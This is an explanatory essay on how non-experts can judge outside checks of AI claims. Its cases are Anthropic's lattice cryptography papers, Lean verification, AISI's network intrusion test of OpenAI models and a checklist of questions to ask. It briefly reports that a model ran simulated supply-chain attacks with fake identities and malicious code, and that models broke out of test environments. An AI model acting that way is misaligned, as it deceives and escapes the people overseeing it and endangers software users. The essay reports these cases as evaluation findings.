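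Some institutions turn this division of labour into a procedure. In court, witnesses have to answer questions from a lawyer who hopes to show that they are wrong. Scientists criticise claims at conferences, and journals send papers to reviewers before publishing them. At universities, examiners who know more than a candidate sum up their verdict in a label, such as "PhD", that strangers can use. Sperber and colleagues think such procedures can filter information better than the same people could by each being careful. They add that the procedures may be inadequate or corrupt, and that an author's reputation too often influences reviewers.

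Other institutions check claims to protect an authority or a dogma. A church censor may read a book carefully before approving it for printing, but he is checking that it agrees with doctrine. Sperber and colleagues do not count this as epistemic vigilance, strictly speaking, because its aim is not truth. Outsiders may struggle to tell these institutions from ones that do aim at truth, since both have examiners, rules and certificates. One useful sign is whether the institution ever reaches a conclusion that the people in charge dislike.

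### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker's computer far too long to solve. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

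On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results found by an internal version of its model Claude. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice problem behind both standards, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older method still in wide use. Anthropic itself said that the attack was theoretical and would need a prohibitive amount of computing power.

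Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Non-experts can rarely repeat a check without understanding the subject, but here they could, because they would only have to run the software. Lean confirms that the formal statements are proved, but not that they mean the same as the sentences in the paper. Suppose someone proves that every lock in a building is secure, but has accidentally left the formal list of locks empty. Lean would accept the proof as valid, even though it wouldn't show that any of the building's locks were secure.

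For a famous theorem, people can compare the formal statement with one that mathematicians already accept. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. A new result has no accepted statement to compare it with. Martin reports that, for the lattice papers, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the text.

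Lean also cannot show whether an attack matters in practice. Non-experts needed cryptographers to judge that, and a panel of 21 had formed just before the papers came out. Anthropic had shared the results with several members on 16 November. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack on the two standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.

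The theorem is still important to specialists because it concerns how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Put simply, if *n* is the size of each component of the lattice, then

*number of steps ≈ n^(c × log n)*

where *c* depends on the number of components and on the details of the attack. Both standards use components of size 256. With logarithms to base 2, log *n* is 8, so if *c* were 1 the attack would take 256⁸ or 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that large computers can already manage. If *c* were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. The formula looks the same in both cases, and only someone who can work out the actual cost can tell a practical attack from a useless one. The panel did this work, with some help from AI models.

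The Cryptography Incident Review Group names its members, most of whom work at universities in several countries, and any other cryptographer can check their estimate against the published papers. This is more reassuring for a non-expert than Steve Weis's description of the panel as independent and "not an Anthropic group", quoted in Kanchwala's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. Weis is a security researcher at Anthropic, and an employee's assurance is weak evidence. One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped to design both standards, so he has a reason to defend them but also knows them unusually well.

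Part of the assessment relies on Anthropic's word. The panel wrote that Anthropic said it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice encryption, and no better quantum attack on lattices with less structure. Martin's article presented the second point as the panel's own finding. An unsuccessful search by one company is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a finding by 21 cryptographers.

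On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. NIST had approved those standards and would have been embarrassed to withdraw them, so its confidence adds little to the panel's calculation. The statement is still useful to organisations as official advice to move to the new standards faster.

| Step | What it settled | What it left open |
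|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's papers | What the company says its model found | Whether the results are right and whether they matter |
| Lean check | The results follow from the formal statements | Whether those statements match the papers, and what the attack would cost |
| Panel's assessment | The attack currently costs far more than older ones | How much cheaper other researchers can make it |
| NIST's statement | The standards remain in force | NIST's reasons, and any findings that companies have not published |

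By then a non-expert could reasonably conclude that this attack did not threaten their data for now and that the move to the new standards should continue, but not that encryption in general was safe. On 2 December, three US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Anyone who read on 1 December that the "encryption-breaking" discovery was harmless, and then stopped following the news, would have wrongly assumed that this covered the other discoveries too.

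Outsiders have almost no way to check the unpublished discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that NIST's statement does not seem to cover these findings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known encryption library, guessed at the discovery from the methods that the National Security Agency told operators to remove. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from an unnamed source that a widely used method was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Neither his secondhand report nor Valsorda's guess amounts to an outside check.

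### The UK institute's network test

AISI published both the result and the conditions of its test of two OpenAI models on the simulated network Zero Energy. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

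A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row, so 12 out of 12 does not prove that the model always succeeds. Readers should also ask what happened in the runs not covered by the phrase "runs that finished". Neither point changes the main result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network.

The test conditions matter more. The safeguards were off, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. There were also no active defenders to shut an intruder out during those 15 hours, and the set-up error gave the models a head start.

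Two real headlines hold up fairly well. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, avoids this problem by giving no time. Neither headline mentions the safeguards, which a reader has to look for in the article. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) answers its own title with "Yes, in a test setting" and gives the conditions in the first paragraph. The headlines in this table are invented:

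| Headline | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| AI models have become much better at hacking this year | Yes. An older OpenAI model failed on the same network. |
| Anyone can now use ChatGPT to break into a company | No. AISI switched off safeguards that apply to public users. |
| AI can beat a company's security team | No. There was no security team. |
| OpenAI's safeguards have failed | No. The test did not involve them. |
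| OpenAI's models are the best hackers in the world | No. AISI has yet to test other companies' latest models on this network. |

An earlier result also supports the first headline, though less directly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an easier AISI network. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Because the two results involve different models and different networks, comparing their success rates cannot show exactly how fast AI is improving.

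AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. The results are good evidence for the rating but could not establish it alone, because the rating concerns many real-world systems and AISI tested one simulated network.

### What to ask about a check

These cases suggest six questions that a non-expert can ask about any check, most of which need no technical knowledge.

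The first is who chose the test. AISI designed Zero Energy itself, so OpenAI could not pick a network that would make its models look better than they are. The cryptographers, by contrast, assessed the results Anthropic sent them. They urged AI companies to share their other attempts, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Without this information, outsiders hear about the successes but cannot tell how many attempts failed.

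The checker's access also matters. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the safeguards off, which no member of the public could have done. The cryptographers did not need access to Claude, because judging a proof does not require knowing who or what wrote it.

Who paid for a check also matters. AISI is part of a government department, so it does not depend on OpenAI for money, though it needs companies to keep giving it access to unreleased models. The cryptographers' home page lists no funder. An institution that depends on a company may still be honest, but readers should want to see more of how it reached its conclusions.

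A fourth question is who could block publication, which may matter more than who paid. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw 80% of the time when there is one, and never reports a flaw that isn't there. A clean report is then five times as likely if the product is sound as if it has a serious flaw, so a reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a flaw should lower that to about 2%. Now suppose the company secretly hires several such testers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. That report is weaker evidence that the product is sound, because each extra tester gives a flawed product another chance to pass.

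| Testers hired | Chance of at least one clean report if there is a flaw | A reader who began at 10% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |

The published report could be identical in all three cases. The power to block a report is harmful mainly because it lets a company choose which of several reports to publish, so it is a good sign if the company and the tester announce a test in advance and promise to publish the results, whatever they are.

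Readers can rarely see such agreements, but they can check whether unwelcome results have been published before. In September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated software projects. This result was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, so it is better evidence of AISI's independence than the Zero Energy result, which agreed with OpenAI's own rating and made its technology look powerful. It does not show that all unwelcome results are published.

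Finally, the check has to address the claim. For example, NIST's confidence in its new standards does not resolve a worry about the older methods. Readers can often spot such a mismatch by writing the claim and the finding side by side.

### Trying the questions on a company's own report

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, is a company's report about its own model. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that NIST was still considering. The other made progress against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. According to The Hacker News (2026), the AES attack applied to only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needed an impractical amount of data.

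| Question | Answer for the July report |
|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Anthropic, which also chose which results to announce |
| What access did checkers have? | Outsiders had two technical papers and materials for reproducing the results |
| Who paid? | Anthropic |
| Who could block publication? | Anthropic |
| Have unwelcome results appeared before? | Some have, since Anthropic also announced that summer that its models had broken out of test environments |
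| Does the check address the claim? | It does for the attacks, but not for how much of the work the model did |

Anthropic controlled nearly everything, yet a non-expert has good reason to believe that the attacks work. Any cryptographer could test them, and one who found a mistake would have been eager to say so. It matters much less who ran a test when outsiders can repeat it. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explained the attacks to the public the day after the announcement. It called the two results "very different in quality" and warned that specialists might disagree.

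Anthropic also said that the model had largely conducted the research itself, while people supplied direction, computing resources and a great deal of checking. This claim matters more to anyone worried about what AI can do. Outsiders can't settle it from the published materials, because an attack works equally well whether a model found it alone or a person steered the model at every step. To check who did what, they would need the full record of the research or a chance to repeat it with the same model.

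### Which claims can outside checks settle now?

Outside checks are most useful for reported test results. They can settle whether a proof is valid, an attack works or a model broke into a particular network, as long as readers remember the conditions under which the answer holds.

Testing can show that a safeguard fails but can't prove that it works, so the value of a clean result depends on how hard the testers tried. A reader learns little from hearing only that nobody got through, but more from hearing that ten specialists with full access failed for six weeks, especially if those specialists have beaten other safeguards.

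Institutions cannot yet tell whether a forecast is right, but they can record it for scoring later. A document may contain both a finding and a forecast, which don't deserve equal trust. The Cryptography Incident Review Group calculated the resources the lattice attack currently requires. It also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and left open whether they would ever threaten the standards. Its members are probably the best people to ask, but their view of future improvements is a judgement that other cryptographers cannot yet test.

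Arguments about what advanced AI would do are the hardest to check from outside. If someone wrote such an argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a computer could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises. But experts usually disagree about what a system far more capable than people would try to do, and the computer could not confirm a premise about that.
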